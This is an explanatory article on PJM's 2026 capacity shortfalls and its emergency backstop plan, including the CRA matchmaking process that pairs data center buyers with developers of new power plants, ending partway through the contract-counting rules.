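# How PJM's 2026 emergency plan pairs proposed data centers with new power plants

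## How does PJM normally make sure there are enough power plants?

PJM Interconnection runs the electricity grid and the wholesale power markets in all or part of 13 eastern US states and Washington, D.C. Its grid is the largest in the United States and serves more than 67 million people, by PJM's count (2026). In April 2026 PJM proposed a one-time emergency plan to secure about 15 gigawatts (15,000 megawatts) of new supply for data centers, partly by introducing companies that build data centers to companies that build power plants. PJM normally secures supply through a yearly auction. The auction began in 2007 and secured enough for the region every time until it fell short in December 2025 and again in July 2026.

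PJM decides from minute to minute which power plants run, forecasts demand, and operates the markets in which plant owners sell. It owns no plants or power lines, and it cannot order anyone to build a plant. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must approve PJM's market rules, so any change to the auction begins with a filing with FERC.

The states set retail electricity rates, issue many of the permits a power plant needs, and decide whether a local utility may own plants. When PJM filed the emergency plan, it told FERC that the plan's success would depend on states protecting their retail customers from cost shifts, as Howland reported in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (2026).

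Two kinds of company connect PJM to electricity customers. The electric distributor is the utility that owns the local wires. It connects new data centers and tells PJM how much new demand to expect from them. PJM reviews these estimates, and its review for the 2026 forecast came out well below what the utilities had submitted, PJM (2025) wrote in a letter from its board. The load-serving entity buys power on behalf of end customers, and PJM bills it for capacity. In some states the distributor does both jobs, while in others retail suppliers compete for customers. An independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, watches the markets for abuse and publishes its own analyses, which are often critical of PJM.

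### Capacity and accredited capacity

A power plant can sell both energy and capacity. Energy is the electricity itself, which PJM's markets price by the megawatt-hour. Capacity is a commitment to be able to deliver power when the grid needs it, and the owner earns money for it even in weeks when the plant hardly runs. Capacity payments exist because the grid needs some plants only on the worst few days of the year, and energy sales on those days may not cover the cost of keeping them open. Economists call this shortfall "missing money".

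Plants break down or run out of fuel, and solar plants stop producing at sunset, so PJM credits each plant only with the output it can count on at the times of highest risk. PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2029/2030 Base Residual Auction*, the current list, gives combined-cycle gas plants (which also use the turbine's waste heat) a rating of 75%. A combined-cycle plant with a nameplate output of 1,000 megawatts (MW) can therefore sell about 750 MW of accredited capacity, which PJM calls unforced capacity, or UCAP.

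The ratings vary widely. A solar farm of the same nameplate size whose panels follow the sun would get 70 MW, largely because PJM now expects much of its shortage risk to fall on winter mornings. A simple gas turbine is rated at 59%, or 76% if it can switch to a second fuel.

### The auction, step by step

The capacity auction, formally the Base Residual Auction, buys capacity for one delivery year, which runs from June 1 to May 31. For example, the July 2026 auction covers the 2028/29 delivery year.

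PJM starts with a forecast of the highest demand in the delivery year, which for 2028/29 was 165,954 MW. It then calculates how much supply would limit shortages to about one event in ten years. For 2028/29, that was 20% more than the forecast peak, or roughly 199,000 MW of nameplate capacity. PJM's plants have an average rating of about 78%, so the target in accredited terms, called the reliability requirement, was 156,013 MW. The requirement is lower than the forecast peak because each accredited megawatt represents more than one megawatt of nameplate capacity.

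Some of this capacity does not go through the auction. Under the Fixed Resource Requirement option, a utility can stay out of the auction by showing PJM a plan to cover its own customers' needs. Areas that supply themselves this way committed 10,864 MW for 2028/29. PJM subtracts their obligations from the requirement before it buys the rest, according to its *2029/2030 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026).

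PJM draws up a demand curve for the remainder. The curve slopes downward, rather than requiring a fixed quantity at any price, because each extra megawatt does less to prevent a blackout than the one before. PJM therefore offers a higher price when capacity is scarce than when there is a surplus. It bases the height of the curve on the estimated cost of building a new plant and on what such a plant would earn from selling energy.

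Then the owners make their offers. Existing plants generally have to take part, and PJM limits what their owners may ask if the market fails a test for market power, as it did in July 2026. PJM stacks the offers from cheapest to dearest. The price is set where the rising line of offers meets the falling demand curve, and every accepted plant receives that same price, however little it asked for. (A zone that cannot import enough power may clear at a higher price of its own, though none has in the last three auctions.)

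The way PJM sets the price in a shortage has come to matter a lot. If the offers run out before they reach the demand curve, PJM draws a vertical line up from the last offer and takes the price where that line meets the curve, according to the Troutman Energy Report, a law firm's publication on energy regulation. The price then comes from PJM's own curve and may be higher than any seller asked for.

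A plant that wins in the auction commits for one year. At $325 per megawatt-day, each accredited megawatt earns about $119,000 that year, which PJM bills to the load-serving entities. For the following year, the owner has to sell again at the next auction's price.

### The price cap and floor

Since 2025 PJM has limited how far the price can move. In February 2025 it asked FERC to lower the maximum from about $500 to about $325 per megawatt-day and add a minimum of about $175 for the 2026/27 and 2027/28 delivery years. FERC agreed. PJM later asked for two more years, and on April 28, 2026 FERC extended the cap and floor to 2028/29 and 2029/30. According to the Troutman Energy Report, FERC reasoned that the limits would keep prices stable while PJM worked on larger reforms. The American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, noted in July that PJM had set up the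 price limits in coordination with the governors of all 13 states.

The cap changes slightly from year to year because PJM sets it at a constant $256.75 per megawatt-day of nameplate capacity, then converts that figure using the rating of a reference plant. That rating fell from 79% to 76% for the next auction, so the cap rises from $325 to $337.83 per accredited megawatt-day, and the floor from $175 to $181.91.

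### The last four results

The table draws mainly on PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The total is the price multiplied by all the capacity bought. Customers as a whole pay less than that, because some load-serving entities own plants or hold contracts that shield them from the auction price.

| Delivery year | Price per megawatt-day | Total | Supply against the reliability requirement |
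|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | Met for the region as a whole |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 (cap) | $16.1 billion | Met, by 139 MW |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 (cap) | $16.4 billion | Short by about 6,600 MW |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 (cap) | $16.4 billion | Short by 6,831 MW |

The price for 2024/25 was $28.92, so the first line of the table is already a ninefold increase. In the year that line covers, two zones fell short of their own requirements and paid higher prices than the rest, according to T&D World's *PJM Interconnection's Capacity Auction Secures Resources to Meet RTO Reliability Requirement* (2024). The figure for the following year's narrow surplus, 139 MW, comes from the American Public Power Association.

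The last three prices were all set by the price cap, so the small differences between them reflect changes in the reference plant's rating rather than in supply and demand.

PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025) put the 2027/28 shortfall at 6,623 MW, while PJM's later documents give 6,517 MW. The difference matches the 106.5 MW that customers had promised to cut when prices rise, which PJM subtracts from the requirement in one calculation but evidently not in the other.

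With a shortfall of this size, PJM expects a reserve margin of 14.7% in the year starting in June 2028, instead of the 20% it wants. PJM says this means slimmer reserves and greater risk, but it does not make blackouts certain.

### How much of the growth comes from data centers?

In the auction for 2027/28, where the shortage first appeared, forecast peak demand was about 5,250 MW higher than the forecast for the year before. Data centers accounted for nearly 5,100 MW (97%) of that increase, according to NRG (2025), a company that sells electricity in the region. The forecast for 2028/29 rose by a further 1,375 MW, which PJM attributes largely to additional large loads (customer sites drawing 50 MW or more, in practice usually data centers). The forecast for 2029/30 is almost 6,000 MW higher still.

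Data centers still use only a little over 7% of the region's energy, according to PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026), but the speed at which they are being added strains the system. A very large data center can appear within 12 to 18 months, and PJM's *Letter From the Board* projects demand growth of up to 30 gigawatts by 2030.

Because everyone pays the same price, added demand raises everyone's bill. The market monitor attributes nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions to data centers, as Howland reported in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). Data centers' share of consumption is far smaller.

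Some of the data centers in these forecasts may never open. In August 2026 Maryland's consumer advocate asked PJM to keep the numbers for the next auction, due in December, open to correction. PJM's chief executive, David Mills (2026), declined to go beyond a change already before FERC, which would remove new large loads without their own new supply from the demand curve. Mills argued that further adjustments would require a waiver from FERC, which would make the auction schedule uncertain. He also argued that they would save customers nothing, because demand would have to fall substantially before the price dropped below the cap.

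State consumer advocates and the market monitor were not persuaded. In November they asked PJM to postpone the auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast, and warned of billions in unnecessary costs, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*. Mills is probably right about small corrections, but removing all data centers would be a large one. The growth they added to the 2027/28 forecast alone amounts to about 70% of the July 2026 shortfall.

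### Why did high prices bring so little new supply?

The July 2026 auction attracted little new capacity, although a ninefold rise in price should in theory encourage companies to build. It cleared 525 MW of new capacity, about a third of one percent of the 156,013 MW requirement. New plants provided 317 MW, and uprates, which increase the output of existing or planned plants, provided the other 208 MW. The previous auction cleared 774 MW of new capacity.

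The total capacity bought in the auction rose by 3,733 MW, but PJM attributes most of the increase to better ratings for plants and to fewer owners holding back capacity. Better ratings also raise the requirement, because PJM states it in accredited megawatts. The requirement rose by 3,613 MW, so the gap barely changed.

The biggest obstacle is that new plants take longer to build than the auction allows. PJM found in its study of the first shortfall that large transformers and gas turbines, which once took about 18 months to arrive, now take three to four years. The schedule for a typical new gas project has stretched from 24 months to 44. PJM designed the auction to run about three years before the delivery year, but after a series of delays it held the December 2025 auction only 18 months ahead and the July 2026 auction 23 months ahead. A developer who started a 44-month project right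 after the July 2026 auction would finish in early 2030, after the delivery year covered by that auction had ended.

A new plant must also get through the interconnection queue before it may connect to the grid. In this process, PJM studies proposed plants and assigns them the cost of the grid upgrades they require.

How much the queue is to blame is disputed. PJM says its reforms are working and the bottleneck is now elsewhere. It points to about 57 gigawatts of projects that have completed its studies, many of which are held up for other reasons. Permitting accounts for 29% of the changes to construction milestones that PJM has recorded since 2023, and developers have terminated about 24 gigawatts of projects with signed connection agreements since 2020. This is good evidence that permission to connect to the grid is not enough to get a plant built. Still, PJM has an interest in making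 this argument, and the same study shows that a plant hoping to run by June 2027 had probably entered the queue between 2015 and 2021, when its investors were looking at prices from 2021 or earlier. The queue was surely part of the problem for plants that might have helped in these two auctions.

The cap has also drawn criticism. Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy Research told Utility Dive, a trade publication, that new plants need "significantly more" than $325 per megawatt-day to be viable. PJM says the cap can also tempt owners to sell their capacity to neighboring regions that pay more.

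PJM tested the cap's effect by rerunning the July 2026 auction without it. The price would have risen to $554.72 across most of the region and $776.69 in northern Illinois, increasing the total cost from $16.4 billion to $29.7 billion. PJM would have obtained only 77 MW more for the additional $13.3 billion, because it had already bought nearly all the available capacity.

This is strong evidence that the cap did not cause the immediate shortage, but much weaker evidence about the long run. The simulation reuses offers that owners made with the cap in place, when a developer who needed $500 had little reason to make an offer. PJM acknowledges that it does not know how owners would have behaved without the cap.

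Lifting the cap would also leave a more basic mismatch between what a plant requires and what the auction offers. PJM estimates that a large new gas plant costs around $2.5 billion and takes roughly five years to build, but the auction promises its owner only one year of income at a time. PJM writes that it designed the market to supplement a plant's energy revenues and never meant it to finance such a project alone. Writing for the Atlantic Council, a think tank, Greene and Willey (2026) argue in *The capacity market crisis is a design problem* that prices spiked because the market has come to depend too heavily on spot prices. They reject the idea that competition itself has failed.

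Trade groups disagree about that conclusion. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, told Utility Dive that the current system rewards owners of existing plants but doesn't attract enough new plants. The Electric Power Supply Association, which represents independent producers, replied that its members had proposed tens of gigawatts of capacity since prices jumped in 2024 but could not get it built fast enough.

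Under PJM's rules, if three auctions in a row fall more than one percentage point below the target reserve margin, PJM must prepare a special "backstop" auction and submit it to FERC. By July 2026, two auctions had fallen that far short. PJM's board had not waited for a third. In January, a month after the first shortfall, it ordered work on a backstop to begin immediately.

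## What did PJM propose in April 2026, and what has become of the 15 gigawatts?

The emergency plan dates to January 16, 2026, when the White House and the governors of all 13 PJM states published a statement of principles calling on PJM to hold an emergency auction for new power plants. Utility Dive reported that they presented it at a White House event with no PJM representative present. A few hours later, PJM's board released its own plan.

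The signatories wanted more than $15 billion worth of new plants that can run around the clock, according to the Department of Energy's *Trump Administration Calls for Emergency Power Auction to Build Big Power Plants* (2026). The $15 billion is separate from the 15 gigawatts that PJM proposed later. It would pay for about six large gas plants at PJM's estimate of $2.5 billion each. New plants would get 15 years of guaranteed revenue. Data centers would pay for this unless they had secured their own new supply or agreed to cut their use in a shortage.

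The principles also urged PJM to start the auction by September 2026, though the signatories could not require it to. *US Data Center Demand* (2026), a comparison of the principles with the board's plan by the law firm Latham & Watkins, reports that the signatories asserted PJM needed no further input from its members before filing the rule changes.

The board agreed that PJM should buy new supply without waiting for a third auction to fall short, but it wanted more time to decide how. According to PJM's *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path* (2026), the board considered the existing backstop rules too vague to use and set no date for the purchase. It asked staff to look at a design from a coalition that included likely sellers (Constellation and Talen, which own power plants) and likely buyers (Google, Amazon and Microsoft).

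### The two phases

PJM's *Critical Issue Fast Path*, published on April 10, proposed a plan with two phases. In the first, from September 2026 to March 2027, PJM and the consulting firm Charles River Associates (CRA) would introduce data center companies to developers of new supply, who would then negotiate their own contracts. PJM calls this bilateral matchmaking because each contract is between a buyer and a seller, and PJM is not a party to it.

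In March 2027 PJM would begin a central procurement, selecting new supply itself to cover whatever the contracts had not. Anyone who had failed to find a partner in the first phase could still take part in the second. PJM acknowledged that it had no direct experience with such contracts. It allowed six months for them because its advisers had said companies would need that long to negotiate and sign.

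### Why contracts came first

Developers and large customers had asked PJM for direct contracts, which they said let them share risks more efficiently and tailor the costs to the project. A data center company might, for example, pay extra for a plant that opens a year sooner. The central procurement doesn't allow this, because PJM applies a single price limit on behalf of everyone. PJM wrote that companies with their own view of what power is worth could act on it in the first phase.

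CRA then asked the industry for more detail in a confidential survey that ran from April 13 to May 6. It received about 450 responses, and an overwhelming majority of the suppliers and buyers who responded said they were ready to start matchmaking, according to the May 27 version of PJM's proposal, *Critical Issue Fast Path* (2026). This is limited evidence of demand, because an introduction takes a company little effort and saying yes did not commit anyone to build or buy anything.

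PJM's board also preferred private contracts because, as it wrote in its January letter, it did not think PJM should be the one procuring long-term commitments over the longer term. When a data center company contracts for a megawatt privately, PJM does not have to buy it and bill someone for it. PJM had expected its yearly auction to encourage such contracts by giving buyers and sellers a public reference price, but the board conceded that the auction had not produced enough of them to support the investment the region needs.

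### Why PJM calls the plan one-time

In April PJM described the procurement as "one-time, transitional" and said it was not a long-term fix. PJM was starting a broader review of its energy and capacity markets and did not want the procurement to replace it. It published a first paper on the review on May 6. The White House and the governors had also asked for a return to "market fundamentals" after the emergency procurement.

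A good argument supports this position. If PJM offered long commitments regularly, developers would have little reason to sell into the yearly auction, which offers one year of income, when they could wait for the next backstop. The auction would then attract even less new supply than it does now.

The purchase happens once, but the resulting commitments last for years. In April PJM proposed commitments of 2 to 15 years, and in May it settled on a fixed period from June 2028 to May 2043. Customers could therefore still be paying for the emergency plan long after PJM has redesigned the market. By May PJM had dropped "transitional" from its description and kept "one-time", the more accurate term.

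### How PJM arrived at 15 gigawatts

PJM calculated the figure of about 15 gigawatts (14.9 according to Utility Dive) by subtracting its forecast of large load for the summer of 2026 from its forecast for the summer of 2029. It stopped at 2029 because it considers its large-load forecasts less certain after that. It left out the areas that supply themselves under the Fixed Resource Requirement option.

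The 15 gigawatts equaled about 9% of PJM's forecast peak demand for 2028/29 and about 19 times the new capacity that had cleared in its most recent auction, in December 2025.

PJM meant it only as a starting point. The electric distributors, which know the data center projects in their own areas, would set the final figures. A distributor could subtract data centers that had contracted for new supply or agreed to curtailment, and any others it thought did not belong in the forecast. It could also add data centers PJM did not know about, or growth among its ordinary customers. Suppose PJM's forecast showed 2,000 MW of new large load in one area. If data centers needing 600 MW had signed contracts for new supply and others needing 400 MW had agreed to curtailment, the distributor would report 1,000 MW. PJM would then add up the figures from all the areas.

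The method measures how much demand will grow, without accounting for the region's existing surplus or shortage of supply. In effect, PJM assumed that every new data center needs matching new supply. This fits the principle that data centers should cover their own needs, but it doesn't estimate the coming shortage, which PJM separately put at 50 to 60 gigawatts within the next decade. The 15 gigawatts would have covered between a quarter and a third of that shortage, which is why PJM wrote that the procurement would only "begin to address" the growth.

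### From March to September, and back to March

FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, said in April that she was "perplexed" by the March 2027 date, since the administration and the governors had asked for September 2026. In May she suggested that PJM might be "too big to function". The following week, on May 19, PJM's board moved the central procurement to September and decided to run it alongside the matchmaking instead of afterwards.

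Paula Conboy, who chairs the board, wrote that waiting until 2027 "presents a heightened reliability risk", as quoted by Acharya (2026) in *PJM moves up 'backstop' reliability auction to September*. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies told Utility Dive that they were not surprised that PJM responded so swiftly to Swett's comments. Those comments probably explain the timing better than the reliability risk does, because PJM already knew about the shortage in April, when it still thought March was soon enough.

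The same letter replaced the 15 gigawatt target, which had lasted less than six weeks. PJM would now buy only enough to cover the shortfall in its next capacity auction, for 2028/29. Jefferies expected this to lower the target to about 9 gigawatts (Utility Dive printed "9 MW", apparently by mistake). When PJM held the auction in July, the shortfall was 6,831 MW.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Target | Timetable for the central procurement |
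|---|---|---|---|
| April 10 | First proposal | About 14.9 GW, the growth in large load from 2026 to 2029 | Starts March 2027, after six months of matchmaking |
| May 19 | Board letter | The shortfall in the coming 2028/29 auction | Starts September 2026, alongside matchmaking |
| July 27 | Board decision | The shortfall of 6,831 MW, less new supply from other sources | Bids September 30 to October 21, results by December 2 |
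| July 31 | Filing with FERC | Same | Same, if FERC approves by September 29 |
| September 29 | FERC order | Same | Suspended for five months |
| October 29 | Amended filing | The same shortfall, recalculated with newer data | Bids March 1 to 28, 2027, final target April 28, results May 10 |

The figure fell from 14.9 gigawatts in April to 6.8 in July mainly because PJM decided to buy less itself and leave the rest of the growth to voluntary private contracts. PJM did not find 8 gigawatts of supply in those months. The 14.9 gigawatts is three years of growth in peak demand, while the 6.8 is the gap between supply and the reliability requirement in a single year, measured in accredited capacity. The difference in units explains little of the drop, because by the ratio PJM used for 2028/29, it takes about 14 gigawatts of accredited capacity to serve 14.9 gigawatts of extra peak demand.

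Running both parts at once also made it harder for contracts to reduce the purchase. CRA planned its first matches for August 2026, and PJM would stop adjusting the target on October 21. A data center company and a developer matched through CRA would have had less than three months to sign, about half the time PJM's advisers had thought necessary.

### The July decision

PJM's members preferred a coalition's plan to replace the fixed target with a voluntary subscription, giving it more than two-thirds of their sector-weighted vote. The board rejected the plan. According to the July letter, PJM's *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path* (2026), the board saw too little assurance that subscribers would cover the whole shortfall. The concern is reasonable because everyone on the grid benefits from the same reserves, so each buyer has some incentive to subscribe for less than its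 share and rely on the others.

Under the board's version, PJM sets the target, and others can lower it only with evidence. PJM's *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026) accepts signed contracts for new supply, new plants in a utility's approved resource plan, and large load sites that have committed to reducing their demand. A few areas could also opt out under narrow conditions. Distributors can no longer raise or lower the target on their own judgment, as the April proposal allowed.

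PJM filed the plan with FERC on July 31. Its fact sheet, *Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026), describes the plan as "a safety net to close the reliability gap". PJM asked for a ruling by September 29 so that bidding could open the next day (Patel, *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen*, 2026).

### FERC's order and the amended filing

FERC ruled on the last possible day. According to *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026), an article on PJM's own news site, PJM Inside Lines, FERC "largely accepted" the proposal but suspended it for five months to settle certain topics. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* that FERC approved the plan only in part and focused on how PJM would allocate the costs. The two accounts are compatible because cost allocation is one part of a long set of rules, but PJM can hardly sign 15-year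 commitments before it knows who will pay for them. PJM postponed the bidding it had planned to open the morning after the ruling.

In October FERC also rejected most of PJM's companion plan for curtailing large loads that come without new supply (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). PJM had designed that plan together with the backstop, and the board wrote in its May letter that joining the backstop was meant to take a data center out of consideration for curtailment. If PJM cannot threaten curtailment, at least for now, data center companies have less to gain from joining.

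The federal government has continued to press PJM on costs, urging it on October 8 to make large new electricity users pay for the power plants and infrastructure they need (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Supports FERC's Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers*, 2026).

PJM filed an amended version on October 29. The amendment changed how PJM would divide the costs among load-serving entities, how much collateral they must post, and what they would owe if they left PJM. If FERC accepts the changes, bidding would now open on March 1, 2027, just after the five months run out. PJM had wanted to finish before its next capacity auction, due in December 2026, but it would now announce the results about five months after that auction.

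The delay has in effect restored the order of events that PJM proposed in April, though the target is now less than half as large. CRA planned to run the matchmaking for six to nine months from August 2026, ending between February and May 2027. By the time PJM accepts bids, companies will have had roughly the six months that PJM first intended. Any contract for qualifying new supply that they sign before PJM fixes its final target can reduce the purchase.

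### Why the purchase could shrink to 630 MW

The target may fall much further. Jefferies analysts think PJM might buy as little as 630 MW, because utilities in the region have lowered their forecasts of large load (Howland, 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). That would be less than a tenth of the July shortfall and about 4% of the original 15 gigawatts.

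Lower forecasts reduce the shortfall because PJM will recalculate it before buying, and the reliability requirement falls with the forecast. For 2028/29 the requirement was about 94% of the forecast peak, so cutting the forecast by 100 MW cuts the requirement by roughly 94 MW. For this alone to reduce the shortfall from 6,831 MW to 630 MW, the forecast peak would have to fall by about 6,600 MW, or 4%, which is almost exactly how much it rose over the last two auctions combined. The estimate therefore implies that nearly all the growth behind the two shortfalls will arrive later than PJM assumed, or not at all.

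Jefferies offered 630 MW as a low figure, and its May estimate was about 2 gigawatts too high, but there is still good reason to expect lower forecasts. PJM now wants distributors to report firm growth in large load before bidding opens, and it would assign costs to each zone according to that growth. A distributor that included a doubtful data center would therefore raise its own zone's share of a 15-year bill. In the ordinary auction, the same mistake raises the price for the whole region, so the distributor's own customers bear only part of the cost. The proposal would give utilities a reason to leave out speculative projects, and possibly some real ones.

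### Has the need gone away?

PJM calculates the target for a single delivery year, so a smaller target is a poor guide to demand in the 2030s. If a data center opens in 2030 instead of 2028, the target no longer counts it, but it will need just as much power when it opens. Before the July auction, Jefferies interpreted an earlier cut in PJM's forecast as "pushouts/delays, NOT weakness in demand", Utility Dive reported. Its analysts expected capacity prices to stay at the cap even if PJM secured another 10 gigawatts.

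It is harder to judge whether the same is true of the fall cuts. If companies have canceled data centers instead of delaying them, PJM's long-range forecasts are too high as well. In July the board expected new large loads to add about 70 gigawatts of demand by 2038. That number may fall, but it would have to fall a very long way to remove the problem. Half of it would still be about five times the July shortfall, and plants with a combined output of about 15 gigawatts have retired since 2022.

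The more serious problem is that PJM bases the size of the purchase on how many data centers it expects in 2028, when most of the new power plants won't be running yet. A developer who wins in May 2027 and takes the typical 44 months to build a gas plant will finish around January 2031. PJM allows for this by accepting projects that start running as late as June 2032, so the purchase will mostly serve the early 2030s. If the data centers expected in 2028 are delayed rather than canceled, PJM will buy too little for the years when the new plants would run.

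PJM's choice of a smaller target still has some merit. A target based on distant forecasts could leave customers paying until 2043 for plants meant to serve data centers that were never built, and the fall in the utilities' forecasts shows that this risk is real. The April target would have carried much more of it. The drawback of the smaller target is that most of the original 15 gigawatts, if the region still needs them, will have to come from contracts that data center companies and developers sign on their own.

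## How does the matchmaking pair a data center with a power plant?

On June 9, 2026, the consulting firm CRA issued a request for proposals on PJM's behalf to find parties to such contracts. Companies that wanted to buy or build new supply had until noon on July 21 to respond. CRA then compares their answers, works out which data centers and power plants would suit each other, and introduces them.

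### Who could take part and what they had to submit

PJM (2026) opened the request to developers and owners of power plants as sellers, and to data center developers, large industrial customers, utilities and hyperscalers (companies such as Google and Amazon that run computing on the largest scale) as buyers. A utility can be a buyer because it may want supply for data centers it expects to serve. Howland (2026), in *PSEG offers data center supply proposals in PJM’s bilateral contracting process*, reported that Public Service Enterprise Group, a New Jersey energy company, had come forward as a seller.

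PJM admits only new generation and new demand response (customers who agree to cut their use when the grid is short of power). If an existing plant signed with a data center, it would stop serving other customers, and the region would be no better off.

Each side fills in a standard form, with one row for each project.

| | Power plant | Data center |
|---|---|---|
| Location and size | Zone, type of plant, nameplate capacity | Zone, electric distributor, requested load, expected load at the grid's peak |
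| Timing | Earliest start of operation | Earliest and latest acceptable start, ramp-up period, date of full load |
| Progress | Queue number and stage of PJM's interconnection study | Stage of development, existing supply arrangements |
| Contract | Preferred structure, shortest and longest term, willingness to split output among buyers | Preferred structure, shortest and longest term |
| Finance | Financing status, security required from a buyer | Credit rating, financial backing, security it can offer |

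CRA classifies each field as mandatory, strongly recommended or optional. A company that leaves a mandatory field blank cannot enter the matching pool. If a company skips a strongly recommended field, CRA lowers its "conversion score", a measure of how likely a match is to end in a signed contract, and may propose fewer partners.

The penalty should favor serious projects, because a developer who already has a site and a place in the queue can easily complete the form. It may also disadvantage companies that have good projects but prefer to keep the details private.

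### CRA's three stages

PJM (2026) published CRA's outline of the method on May 27. CRA first screens each pairing for feasibility, passing or failing it on location, timing and minimum scale. It drops a pairing if the plant could not deliver its power to the data center, or if the two schedules are too far apart.

CRA has loosened the location test since May, when it treated location as a hard constraint. Its June request gave priority to projects in the same zone or in zones that are electrically close, and reserved the right to ignore location in later rounds when a buyer wants only capacity. The exception makes sense because capacity has lately had a single price across the region, so location matters less for it than for energy. Energy prices vary across the grid, and a data center that buys energy from a distant plant risks seeing the two local prices drift apart.

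CRA next scores the surviving pairs on how well their megawatts match, on credit, and on commercial terms such as contract length. Credit matters because of how developers finance power plants, as one participant explained in comments that PJM (2026) collected in May. A developer typically sets up a separate company to own a single plant and borrow against its future income. If the income stops, the lender can claim only what that company owns, so before lending it wants to be very sure that the buyer of the plant's power will keep paying. In the central procurement, PJM's settlement company makes the payments and can collect the money for them from customers across the region. But in a private contract, the lender depends on whichever buyer the developer has found, and many of the likely buyers have no public credit rating.

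This objection is weak for Google or Microsoft, whose credit is better than that of most utilities. It is stronger for a data center developer that is borrowing to build and has no tenant yet. CRA therefore asks what security each buyer could offer, such as a parent company's guarantee, a bank's letter of credit or cash, and compares this with what the power plant developer requires.

In the third stage, CRA shortens the list further based on which technologies the buyer prefers, how mature each project is, and whether there is room to expand. Each data center company then receives a shortlist of suppliers, and CRA arranges a first meeting.

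CRA has named these factors but has not published their weights. It told respondents that it would not rely on a single score and might also consider qualitative matters such as development risk. A company that gets few introductions may therefore find it hard to tell why. The published criteria do not include price, so two companies can match closely on them and then learn at their first meeting that one wants far more than the other will pay.

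### Matching everyone at once

CRA compares all the feasible pairings together instead of serving companies one at a time. Suppose one data center could use either of two plants, while a second could use only the larger plant. If CRA served the first data center before considering the second, and gave it the larger plant, the second would get nothing. Comparing all the pairings lets CRA match the first data center with the smaller plant and the second with the larger one.

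One plant can also serve several data centers, and one data center can buy from several plants. This is probably the most useful part of the service. PJM acknowledged in April that companies already sign such contracts successfully without its help, but said it could add good timing and help in combining several contracts to cover one need. A large technology company has little need for a consultant to find a power plant developer. It is harder to find several medium-sized plants whose sizes and opening dates together meet one site's needs, particularly when the developers have not made their plans public.

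Some introductions won't produce a deal. CRA returns rejected and unmatched megawatts to the pool, runs the comparison again and proposes new pairings. Because CRA matches megawatts, a data center company that has covered two-thirds of its need should be able to seek the remaining third in another round.

### What PJM and CRA leave to the companies

CRA passes on only contact details, and only to companies that have agreed in writing to keep them confidential. It may publish anonymous totals, and PJM must hand over information if a law or court requires it. Companies that want to tell each other more can sign their own non-disclosure agreement.

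After the first meeting, PJM and CRA stay out of the negotiations. There is no standard contract, and PJM (2026) said in its May presentation that the contracts were outside its purview and set no specific requirements for them. Companies can also find each other and sign without CRA. Nobody who responded to the request has to sign anything.

The two companies therefore have to settle the hardest questions themselves: the price, who pays if the plant opens late or the data center never opens, and who makes up the difference if PJM later lowers the plant's rating. A standard contract would have given them a starting point and perhaps saved some weeks. But it would have been hard to write one that suited both a buyer who wants five years of capacity and a buyer who wants twenty years of capacity and energy.

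PJM already had a public bulletin board where companies could post capacity and find buyers or sellers. It is part of Capacity Exchange, the online system for PJM's capacity market. PJM calls the board underused and blames its "public and decentralized nature". A company that posts there shows its interest to everyone, including its competitors, and has to find a partner on its own. With CRA, a company describes its plans in confidence, and CRA acts as an intermediary and searches for a partner. The disadvantage is that participants see only the partners CRA has picked, whereas on the board they can look through every posting.

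### An invented example

Suppose a company is building a data center in the service area of the utility AEP Ohio. (The data center and the plants in this example are imaginary, but the conversion factors are PJM's.) The site will reach its full load of 600 MW during the 2028/29 delivery year and will draw all of it when the region's demand is highest. The company will accept new supply that starts by June 2031.

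The company first needs to know how much accredited capacity to look for. PJM's *DRAFT Manual 18 Attachment F* (2026) multiplies peak load by 0.9401 to get accredited capacity for 2028/29, a factor that already includes the site's share of the region's reserves. The company therefore needs 600 MW × 0.9401, or about 564 MW.

Three developers have proposed plants. The table uses PJM's current ratings, which apply to the 2029/30 delivery year.

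| Proposed plant | Zone | Start | Nameplate | Rating | Accredited capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant A, combined-cycle gas | Same as the data center | June 2030 | 500 MW | 75% | 375 MW |
| Plant B, gas turbine with a second fuel | Neighboring | June 2029 | 250 MW | 76% | 190 MW |
| Plant C, combined-cycle gas | Same as the data center | December 2031 | 800 MW | 75% | 600 MW |

The pairing with Plant C fails the screen because the plant would open six months after the latest date the company will accept. Plant C is in the right zone and could cover the whole need alone, but it would be too late. CRA would keep it in the pool for a data center with a later deadline.

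Plants A and B both start in time. Plant B is in another zone, but CRA can accept it if the two zones are electrically close. Neither plant is large enough alone, but together they provide 565 MW, just above the 564 MW the company needs, so they would score well on size. CRA would then compare the other terms. If the developer of Plant A insists on a contract of at least 15 years and the data center company will sign for no more than 10, the pair would score poorly despite the good fit in size.

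The buyer's preferences could still change the result in the third stage. If the buyer strongly preferred carbon-free power, both gas plants would move down its list. Solar alone would be a poor replacement, because at PJM's 7% rating the buyer would need about 8,000 MW of panels to get 564 MW of accredited capacity.

In practice, the company would want a margin larger than 1 MW because PJM's ratings change. A drop of three percentage points, like the recent one for PJM's reference plant, would reduce the capacity credited to Plants A and B by about 22 MW in total, although the company's requirement would probably fall somewhat too.

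### How PJM counts a signed contract

If the company signs with both developers, PJM subtracts the 564 MW from the amount it plans to buy in the central procurement. Starting from the July shortfall of 6,831 MW, the target would fall to 6,267 MW.

Under the August draft of PJM's rules, a contract must meet three conditions to count:

- It must cover at least five delivery years.
- The new supply must start operating before June 1, 2032.
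- The data center must have a signed service agreement showing that it will come online in the 2027/28 or 2028/29 delivery year.

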